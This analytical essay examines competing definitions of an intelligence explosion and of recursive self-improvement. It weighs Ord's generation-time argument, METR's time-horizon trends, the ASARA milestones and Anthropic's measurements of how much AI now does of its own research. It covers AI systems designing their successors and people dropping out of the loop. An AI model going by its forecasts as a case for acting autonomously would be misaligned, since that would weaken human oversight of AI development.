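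The full-stack type is the most likely to accelerate because robots that can build everything, including more robots, would double their output whenever they doubled in number, and any improvement in the robots would make output more than double. But it also has the longest delays. Progress that doubled in four years, then three and a half, then three would be accelerating, but it would not fit years of progress into months. A full-stack explosion might therefore meet a test based on acceleration decades before it met one based on speed.

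Davidson and colleagues would also call it an intelligence explosion if replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster and progress then continued at a steady pace. Tyler's steady chain reaction would qualify on this view if it were fast enough.

### Generation time

Ord objects to the mathematics of acceleration. Economists usually model the feedback with a smooth equation in which capability A grows at a rate of kA^p. If p is 1, growth is exponential, but if p is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. (Ord calls this exponent r, but it differs from Eth and Davidson's r. In the smooth version of their model, p = 2 − 1/r, so p exceeds 1 exactly when their r does.) *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models feedback from the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research.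 In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

Ord points out that real feedback happens in rounds, because a person or an AI has to design and train a new model before it can help with the next one. Similarly, when a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total by then is also finite, however fast the additions grow.

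A finite-time singularity needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must fall towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Halving it every round is quick enough, but rounds of 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on are not. Capability must also grow without limit as the rounds go on. Ord proves that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient.

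Ord's examples show that the size of each gain matters little to whether there is a singularity. If the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A, A reaches infinity after about 101 months, even though the rounds are barely shorter and the gains are tiny and shrinking.

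A shrinking doubling time can therefore mislead. Imagine an AI company that releases a model every three months. The first new model is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, and keeps heading for zero. But each generation still takes three months, so capability never reaches infinity.

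Growth of this kind is faster than exponential but has no singularity. In smooth equations it is a narrow special case, such as growth at a rate of A × log(A), which could arise if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. When Ord models progress in discrete rounds instead, it becomes the normal form of accelerating growth, because nobody knows how to bring the time between generations close to zero.

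Hardly anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, so Ord's theorem doesn't refute a forecast that people actually hold. It does change the likely course of an explosion. Ord describes four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential progress.
2. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and progress accelerates.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and if each one still improves AI by the same proportion, progress settles into a much faster exponential.
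4. AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

The two kinds of definition give different results for the third phase, when progress is at its fastest but doubling times have stopped falling. By a definition based on speed, the explosion is then at its height, while by one that requires acceleration, it is over. It is odd to call an explosion over when progress is at its fastest, which is a good reason to prefer speed as the test.

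Training a new model takes about three months. If that stayed the same while a year's worth of progress took five weeks, each new model would have to improve on the last by two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace. Some feedback loops are much quicker. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, and the later stages of training take far less time than the first. Ord expects gains from the quickest loops to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

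### Whose clock, and which measure

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what an intelligence explosion would look like from inside. If the researchers are programs running on computers that keep getting faster, people outside see each improvement arrive sooner than the last. The programs speed up along with their computers, so each improvement seems to them to take as long as before. In Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the chips they design, each doubling of speed still takes 18 months of the researchers' own time, as in an ordinary Moore's law.

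Hutter's point has become less exotic. In November 2026, Cotra estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI might have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She compared this to living in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. If AI capability is advancing only twice as fast as before, it is advancing at a fifth of the old pace by the clock inside the bubble. Over the same year, outsiders would see a speedup, while a researcher at the company who counts progress per unit of work would see ideas getting much harder to find.

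For most purposes, calendar time is the right measure of the speed of progress. Governments, courts and schools run on it, and Hinton and colleagues worry about how little of it there would be.

The choice of measure is a bigger problem. Hutter thinks of intelligence as the ability to reach goals in a wide range of environments. On the measure he and Shane Legg proposed, an agent's score is a weighted average of its success in all computable environments. This score has a maximum, so it can't go to infinity. In Eth and Davidson's model, the efficiency of AI software has no maximum. The same progress could therefore look like an explosion in software efficiency but a gradual approach to a limit in Legg and Hutter's score.

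Ord works out which conclusions hold when the scale changes. If A reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so switching between them can't create or remove a singularity. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may be slower than exponential on the other, so whether "each doubling comes faster" depends on the scale as well as on AI. The same is true of "twice as fast". Cotra explains that METR's figure for Anthropic comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Gaining twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down.

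Some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any hour of its work, and its chance of getting through an hour without one rises by half a percentage point each quarter.

| Quarter | Chance of getting through an hour | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 34 hours |
| 2 | 98.5% | 46 hours |
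| 3 | 99% | 69 hours |
| 4 | 99.5% | 138 hours |
| 5 | 100% | Unlimited |

Progress in the last column accelerates towards a singularity in the fifth quarter, while progress in the middle column follows a straight line that ends at perfect reliability. Ord calls the singularity in the last column a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for one that comes from the way people measure something. METR uses roughly the last column's measure for AI.

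### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, is the closest thing to a public measure of how fast AI is improving. According to *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, the horizon used to double every seven months, and one later doubling took four. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

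So progress on this measure has roughly doubled in speed. Converting each proposed threshold into a doubling time shows how far that is from an explosion.

| Threshold | Speedup | Doubling time needed, starting from 7 months | Doubling time needed, starting from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "dramatically accelerated progress" | 2 times | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| Three years of progress in one year | 3 times | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
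| One year of progress in five weeks | 10 times | 3 weeks | 11 days |
| Ten years of progress in four months | 30 times | 1 week | 4 days |

The first row is a threshold from Anthropic's safety policy, not a definition of an intelligence explosion. Cotra explains that progress passes this threshold when it is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its report, thinks Anthropic already has.

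A doubling time of 3.6 months just about meets the first threshold, and none of the others, when measured against the old seven-month trend. If the four-month doubling time also belongs to the period before AI contributed much, the first threshold becomes two months and progress misses it. The baseline for METR's comparison at Anthropic is uncertain too. Cotra says it compares the year from October 2025 with the previous twelve months, while Mowshowitz gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. Measuring against "today's pace" makes the problem worse, because every speedup becomes part of the next baseline. Progress could then get far faster over a decade without ever passing the threshold.

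The definition by acceleration is closer to being met. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to four and then to 3.6, but the latest drop is only a tenth and could easily be noise. As a rough check, METR's horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which fits either a steady pace of about four months or a slight acceleration.

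METR also changed the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR had good reason for the change, since the earlier set stopped at 16 hours and could not measure the best models. But a difference between the old and new doubling times may partly reflect the change in tasks.

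The time horizon also covers some abilities much better than others. METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that the training method behind recent gains in coding and mathematics works best where a computer can check the answer, which isn't the case when choosing a research direction. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests. An AI with an infinite horizon could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

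The trend still matters because software work makes up much of AI research. But it supports only the claim that the checkable tasks AI can take on are getting longer about twice as fast as they used to, which is narrower than the claim that "intelligence is exploding".

### Why the doublings got shorter

A shorter doubling time counts as feedback only if AI helped to shorten it. AI companies have also been spending more on chips and hiring more people, and in some years they find a better method. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speedup to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning made progress easier for a while, whether people or AI did the research. That could explain part of the fall in doubling time from seven months to four without any feedback from AI.

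The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from Anthropic. According to Cotra's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), progress may have begun to speed up for a mixture of reasons, but AI is probably most of the reason it is still going faster. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion, so outsiders can't check how well METR ruled out other causes, such as more computing power. Extra staff are an unlikely explanation, since Cotra thinks the number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's guess of 80 per cent into a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. Multiplying that by about 1.2 for everything else gives a total speedup of about two times. The paper still places the intelligence explosion in 2027, so it doesn't count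 the present speedup as one.

Cotra gets her figure of ten times as much productivity by working backwards from a doubling in the growth rate of AI capability. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for other causes, she uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers have to do 4 to 9 times as much work, the square of that range. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times.

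The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption that experiments and people matter equally. If experiments mattered less, a much smaller gain in productivity would explain the same doubling.

Even if AI caused the whole speedup, that would not show that the loop can keep accelerating by itself. A company can run more AI researchers by buying more chips, so part of what looks like feedback may come from spending. Eth and Davidson define r with chips held fixed to exclude this effect, but Anthropic has published no figure that does the same. Davidson accordingly made a large change to his view of how soon AI will do all AI research, but only a moderate one to his view of whether an explosion will follow. He thinks the doubled pace rules out the claim that a shortage of computing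 power for experiments already holds everything back. The shortage could still slow progress later, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, both for the long first stage of training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If generations are getting shorter, the acceleration will probably end when they reach their minimum length. That limit won't stop the acceleration if generations stay the same length and each one achieves more.

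## Definitions by how much of the research AI does

AI progress can speed up because a company buys more chips, or stay at the same pace while AI takes over most of the work, so many writers date an intelligence explosion by how much of the research AI does. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) listed the terms that 28 publications since Good's paper have used for this and related ideas, and found that other writers took up only a handful of them. One of these terms, ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), already has three very different meanings.

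### Three meanings of ASARA

Eth and Davidson, who coined the term in 2025, meant AI that can substitute for "any remote R&D workers" at the leading AI companies. The word "any" makes this demanding. A system that writes excellent code but can't tell which experiment is worth running wouldn't qualify, because companies pay some researchers for that judgement. The definition doesn't include price or speed, so AI that did every researcher's job at the same pace for ten times the salary would qualify without speeding up research.

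Davidson and Houlden closed that gap in the same year by defining ASARA as AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would get 900,000 researcher-years of thought every year, 900 times as much as before, and each AI would do a person's year of work in about 12 days. This definition depends on the company's chips as well as the model's ability, so the same model could count as ASARA at a company with enormous data centres but not at a company with fewer chips.

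*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) uses the least demanding definition, which covers any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. Field, Douglas and Krueger kept the wording broad to avoid leading the researchers they interviewed. AI has met this definition, since Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the company's new code by May 2026. AI arguably met it even during the interviews in August and September 2025, when programmers had been using the coding agent Claude Code for about six months.

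The difference between the three meanings matters because Eth and Davidson predict that ASARA, as they define it, would set off a runaway loop. Anyone who applies the broad meaning to that prediction will conclude that it has already failed.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a similar milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. In its December 2025 version, this AI does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies. Davidson and Houlden use the same numbers, but their copies only have to be as good as the people they replace. The best researcher at a company may be much better than the typical one, so the superhuman AI researcher could arrive noticeably later.

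### Crossover, parity and two kinds of RSI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the "crossover" as the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. The design effort in his formula depends mostly on how many people the project hires before the crossover, and mostly on how capable the system is afterwards, so that improvements to the system then increase the effort going into further improvement. "Mainly" presumably means more than half, but the crossover would have quite different dates depending on whether one measured lines of code, working hours or good ideas.

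Cotra avoided that problem in April 2026 by asking what would happen if one side left. In the passages that Cunningham quotes, she defines three milestones for any sector of the economy:

- Adequacy: machines can just barely keep producing something without people.
- Parity: removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people.
- Supremacy: removing the people would speed things up.

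Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year, but would make 60 without AI and 5 without people. It has passed adequacy, since the AI alone could make some progress. It is still far from parity, because removing the people would reduce progress by 95 units, while removing the AI would reduce it by 40. It reaches parity when the AI alone could make more than 60 units, and supremacy when the AI alone could make more than 100.

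Cotra's test also separates today's AI from the older loops that Tyler and Naam described. Intel's computers never came near adequacy, however much they contributed, because they could do nothing without the company's engineers.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark at first used a strong definition. In a May 2026 issue of his newsletter Import AI, he wrote about "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. In June he distinguished two kinds of recursive self-improvement (RSI). "Maximalist" RSI, like his May definition, requires an AI smart enough to design its successor autonomously. "Prosaic" RSI is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves", in which people can stay involved.

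The maximalist kind, despite its name, is less demanding than supremacy. An AI that could design its successor alone, but took three times as long as it would with human colleagues, would meet the maximalist definition but fall short of supremacy. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition of "intelligence explosion" that includes both of Clark's kinds. In it, AI builds better AI, faster each time, and the process stops needing people only "past a certain point", so an explosion can begin well before then.

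### Who writes the code

The most familiar evidence is the share of code that AI writes. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Its share was in the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. The 80 per cent figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because some of Claude's code goes untraced and the remainder includes files that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, have put the share at 90 per cent or more.

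In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of those lines, it wrote 6.4 times the 2024 amount, and the rest was still 1.6 times the 2024 amount. So Claude could have reached 80 per cent without replacing any human code. It did replace a great deal, since some engineers had not written any code for months, but the percentage alone doesn't show this.

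Favaro and Clark acknowledge that an eightfold increase in lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does work nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were no doubt useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so Claude did not save four years of work. In an earlier argument about such figures, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

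Code is also only part of the job. Somebody has to decide what to build and which results to believe.

### Research tasks

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed a broader measure. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, says that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

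To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

This is much better evidence than lines of code, because it covers research as well as programming. But Claude was already collaborating on nearly everything, so a large amount of work may have been just below the line before the jump from 1 to 26 per cent. If a modest improvement lets Claude finish a task without people stepping in halfway, the task moves up a level, and thousands can move at about the same time. An unweighted count of tasks also treats choosing the next model's design and tidying a data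 set as equal.

The essay by Favaro and Clark shows more clearly which parts of research AI can do. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedups depend on how inefficient the original code is, but the comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code.

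A second experiment gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, the question of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 per cent. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but the computing cost only about $18,000. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

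People still mostly choose the direction of research, and Anthropic has made one attempt to measure how well models can do it. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. Because the researchers had chosen badly at these moments, their choices were easier than usual to improve on. At 127 other moments, where the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20 per cent of the time.

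Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own output. This is a problem for Anthropic, which used Claude to judge how autonomous Claude was and whether its ideas beat a person's. In the 127 strong moments, the judge sided with the person about four times out of five, which is some evidence against a large bias. It doesn't rule out a smaller one, and a bias of a few points would be enough to bring the 51 per cent result below half.

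### Epoch AI's test

In November 2026 Epoch AI, the organisation behind the automation scale, tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. According to *Our latest work*, none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

This is the most direct evidence against the claim that AI meets Eth and Davidson's definition. Epoch's employees do remote research, and AI could not substitute for them. They don't train frontier models, so AI might do better at the engineering that makes up much of the work at an AI company. But Favaro and Clark report that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

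The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem, because a model can fall short of an employee's standard and still do most of a task for someone who checks and corrects its work. This is roughly what Anthropic means by leading a task under supervision.

### How much faster AI makes one lab

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The estimate combines METR's figure of a doubled pace with a guess that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

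Both inputs are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. The team found that scores on the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If 1.4 is right, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only 1.3.

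Anthropic also had trouble judging where it stood. In a public document in August 2026, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

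Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the same kinds of project. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to think so. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed out that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

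Even a real fourfold gain would not make progress four times as fast, because research also needs chips and time for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast. It takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8 times, while a remark by Anthropic implies about 40, which it rejects as far too high. Cotra's estimate was about 10. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, these guesses translate as follows.

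| Whose estimate | Speedup of researchers needed to double progress | Speedup of progress if researchers are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Cotra | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times |

So the staff's fourfold estimate and the AI Futures Project's 1.7 are roughly compatible, unless Anthropic is right about the 40.

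The same 1.7 gives a rough test for parity. If losing its AI only undid that speedup, Anthropic would keep 1/1.7, or 59 per cent, of its present speed. At parity, AI working without people would have to do better than that. AI that completes none of the measured work on its own falls far short. The 59 per cent threshold is slightly too high, since engineers who haven't written code for months would probably do worse at first than they did in 2024.

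Adequacy is harder to judge, because no company has tried doing its AI research without human researchers. Agents that already had a goal and a scoring rule could probably keep making training code more efficient for a while, which would count as limping along in Cotra's sense. It is much more doubtful that they could produce a better frontier model without anyone to choose the goals.

The table puts the definitions in rough order from weakest to strongest.

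| Definition | What it requires | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASARA (Field and colleagues) | AI contributes meaningfully to frontier models | Met |
| Prosaic RSI (Clark) | AI speeds up the labs, and the speedup compounds | The speedup is probably real, but the compounding is unproven |
| Adequacy (Cotra) | AI makes some progress without people | Plausible for engineering with fixed goals, otherwise doubtful |
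| Crossover (Bostrom) | Improvement comes mainly from the AI's own work | Met for writing code, not for leading research tasks |
| Maximalist RSI (Clark) | AI can design its successor alone | Not met |
| Parity (Cotra) | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | Not met |
| ASARA (Eth and Davidson) | AI can replace any remote researcher | Not met |
| Supremacy (Cotra) | Progress would be faster without people | Not met |
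| ASARA (Davidson and Houlden) | 30 AIs at 30 times human speed replace each researcher | Not met |

### "The takeoff has started" and "We are not there yet"

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A year later, Favaro and Clark wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." AI was doing far more of the research by then, so the later statement looks like a retreat.

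Altman's essay and Favaro and Clark's Anthropic essay don't contradict each other, because they define recursive self-improvement differently. Altman called AI tools that help scientists build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and said explicitly that this was not the same as a system updating its own code with complete autonomy. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Altman could accept that no such system existed in 2026, and Favaro and Clark could accept that AI was speeding up AI research in 2025, since their own charts show it.

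Anthropic has also used the looser sense. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was seeing "early signs" of AI speeding up the development of AI, and called this recursive self-improvement. The essay that says "not there yet" came out a month later. Clark's distinction between prosaic and maximalist RSI, from the same month, resolves the apparent contradiction, and it is a pity that the essay didn't use it.

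OpenAI has been less precise about how much of its own research AI does. In December 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) mentions, it wrote that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share what they learn. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called automating scientific discovery one of the company's main priorities. Neither statement specifies how much AI does now. The best public evidence is the OpenAI data that Naam used, in which the tasks AI could reliably complete would take a person only about 12 minutes.

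People also disagree about how far off the stronger milestone is. Clark told Axios in May that there was a better than 60 per cent chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full RSI less than a year away. *RSI Is the New AGI* collects more sceptical reactions to Anthropic's essay, including one from Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who pointed to shortages of data and computing power. The business professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in the essay alongside a lot of sincere belief. It may contain both, since Anthropic sells the coding agent whose achievements it is measuring.

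### Why a rising share does not prove a loop

A company could use one AI model for all its research and never replace it. AI's share of the research would be 100 per cent, but there would be no feedback, because the improved models would never do any research. A feedback loop requires each new model to be a meaningfully better researcher than the last.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, make the distinction with a formula:

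Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is whatever changes from version k to the next, such as a model or the software around it, and Φ is the feedback that guides the change. I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. X can get better for many rounds while I stays the same, but recursive self-improvement begins only when I improves too. At an AI company, the improver consists of researchers, AI agents, chips and procedures working together. A better model improves one part of the improver, and the other parts may limit how much the whole improves.

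Research can also get harder as fast as AI takes it over. In this invented example, AI does its share instantly, so only the human work takes time.

| Model generation | Work needed, in weeks for the human team alone | AI's share | Weeks it actually takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| 3 | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 4 | 800 | 95% | 40 |

AI's share of the research rises steeply, and by the fourth generation the company would depend heavily on it. Yet every generation takes 40 weeks, so release dates alone would show no change. Anthropic's acceleration suggests that actual development has sped up, unlike in this example, but that conclusion comes from measuring the pace of research rather than AI's share of it.

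Favaro and Clark argue that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because people would spend their time on setting directions, a small part of the work, and each of them would steer far more research than before. This argument supports a large speedup but not a compounding one. If setting directions is 5 per cent of the work and people never get faster at it, research can never go more than 20 times as fast, however much Claude improves. Anthropic has already run into a similar limit, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. The company has responded with an automated reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so bottlenecks can be eased. Easing each one adds to the speedup, and how long that continues depends on which bottlenecks remain.

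The share is also a poor guide to the future because it can't exceed 100 per cent. It rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, which is nearly five doublings, and there is room for fewer than two more. Its growth will therefore have to slow even if the loop isn't weakening. The loop might even be strongest after the share stops rising, when AI does all the research and each generation does it faster. The effect could also be strong before full automation. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

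Anthropic's test with the training code comes closest to measuring the improver directly. Successive models do the same research job, and they have become far better at it. But because the starting code never changes, the test covers only the easier of the two conditions in antigonus's comment, that a smarter designer reaches a fixed target sooner. To test the harder one, Anthropic would have to give each model the code its predecessor had already optimised, on the same chips, and see whether it finds the next doubling faster than its predecessor found the last.

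## Whether unclear terms have distorted the debate about timing

Two people who expect exactly the same future can give different dates for the intelligence explosion. One may date it from AI doubling the pace of research, the other from AI replacing every researcher. Some of the disagreement about when it will come may therefore be an effect of the phrase. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The word "explosion" makes people think of something that starts at a particular moment.
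2. People therefore ask when the intelligence explosion will begin.
3. If AI takes over research gradually, there is no such moment, so the question is badly posed.
4. Some disagreement about dates therefore comes from the word, and would disappear if people said exactly what they were timing.

Tyler made a version of this argument when he asked whether anyone should time Google's takeoff from 1996.

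The second step describes public debate well. According to Smith, almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco or on technology blogs centres on an event in which AI passes a threshold and becomes godlike almost at once.

The third step goes too far, because the question of when a gradual process happens can be answered once somebody picks a threshold. Nightfall is gradual, but anyone can look up when the sun will be six degrees below the horizon, the usual definition of the end of civil twilight. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point about recursive self-improvement (RSI). It argues that RSI won't start at an exact moment, but that it is still useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, with people increasingly out of the loop and every reason to expect further acceleration.

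The faster AI progress speeds up, the less the choice of threshold affects the date. Writers have proposed thresholds that run from about 2 to 30 times the old pace of progress, a range of nearly four doublings. Two people with identical expectations could give dates almost four years apart if the speedup doubles every year, but less than a year apart if it doubles every three months. Differences of a decade or more probably need another explanation, because with yearly doubling a 13-year gap would require thresholds that differ by a factor of about 8,000.

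If unclear terms are causing the disagreement about timing, people who define "intelligence explosion" the same way should roughly agree on its date, and this can be tested.

### Shared words with several meanings

Most of the terms in Cunningham's June 2026 catalogue appear in only one publication. An example is PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which the writer Holden Karnofsky coined in 2021 for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science. A term like that is unlikely to confuse anyone, because nobody thinks they know what it means before reading the definition.

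Terms that many writers share cause more trouble. Cunningham quotes several definitions of "singularity", including Vinge's, Hanson's, one by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and one by the economist William Nordhaus.

| Writer | What "singularity" means |
|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | The creation of superhuman intelligence, after which old models of the world no longer apply |
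| Hanson, 2008 | A break with past trends, after which the world economy doubles every week to every month |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019 | Machine intelligence or economic output that grows without limit in a finite time |
| Nordhaus, 2021 | Economic growth above 20 per cent a year |

At Nordhaus's rate of 20 per cent a year, an economy doubles every 3.8 years. At Hanson's slowest rate, one doubling a month, it grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Somebody could therefore consistently expect a singularity in 2035 by Nordhaus's definition and none at all by Hanson's.

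Even a single author's usage can change. In 2021 Davidson defined "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. In his 2026 paper with Halperin and colleagues, it means growth faster than exponential. An economy that grew by 2 per cent, then 2.1, then 2.2 would meet only the 2026 definition, while one that grew by a steady 40 per cent would meet only the 2021 definition.

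All these writers explain what they mean, so a careful reader can distinguish their meanings. The catalogue is evidence that people could easily confuse one another, but it doesn't show that anyone got a date wrong as a result. The history of "slow takeoff" is much better evidence of actual misunderstandings.

### "Slow" takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition of "slow takeoff" in 2018. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

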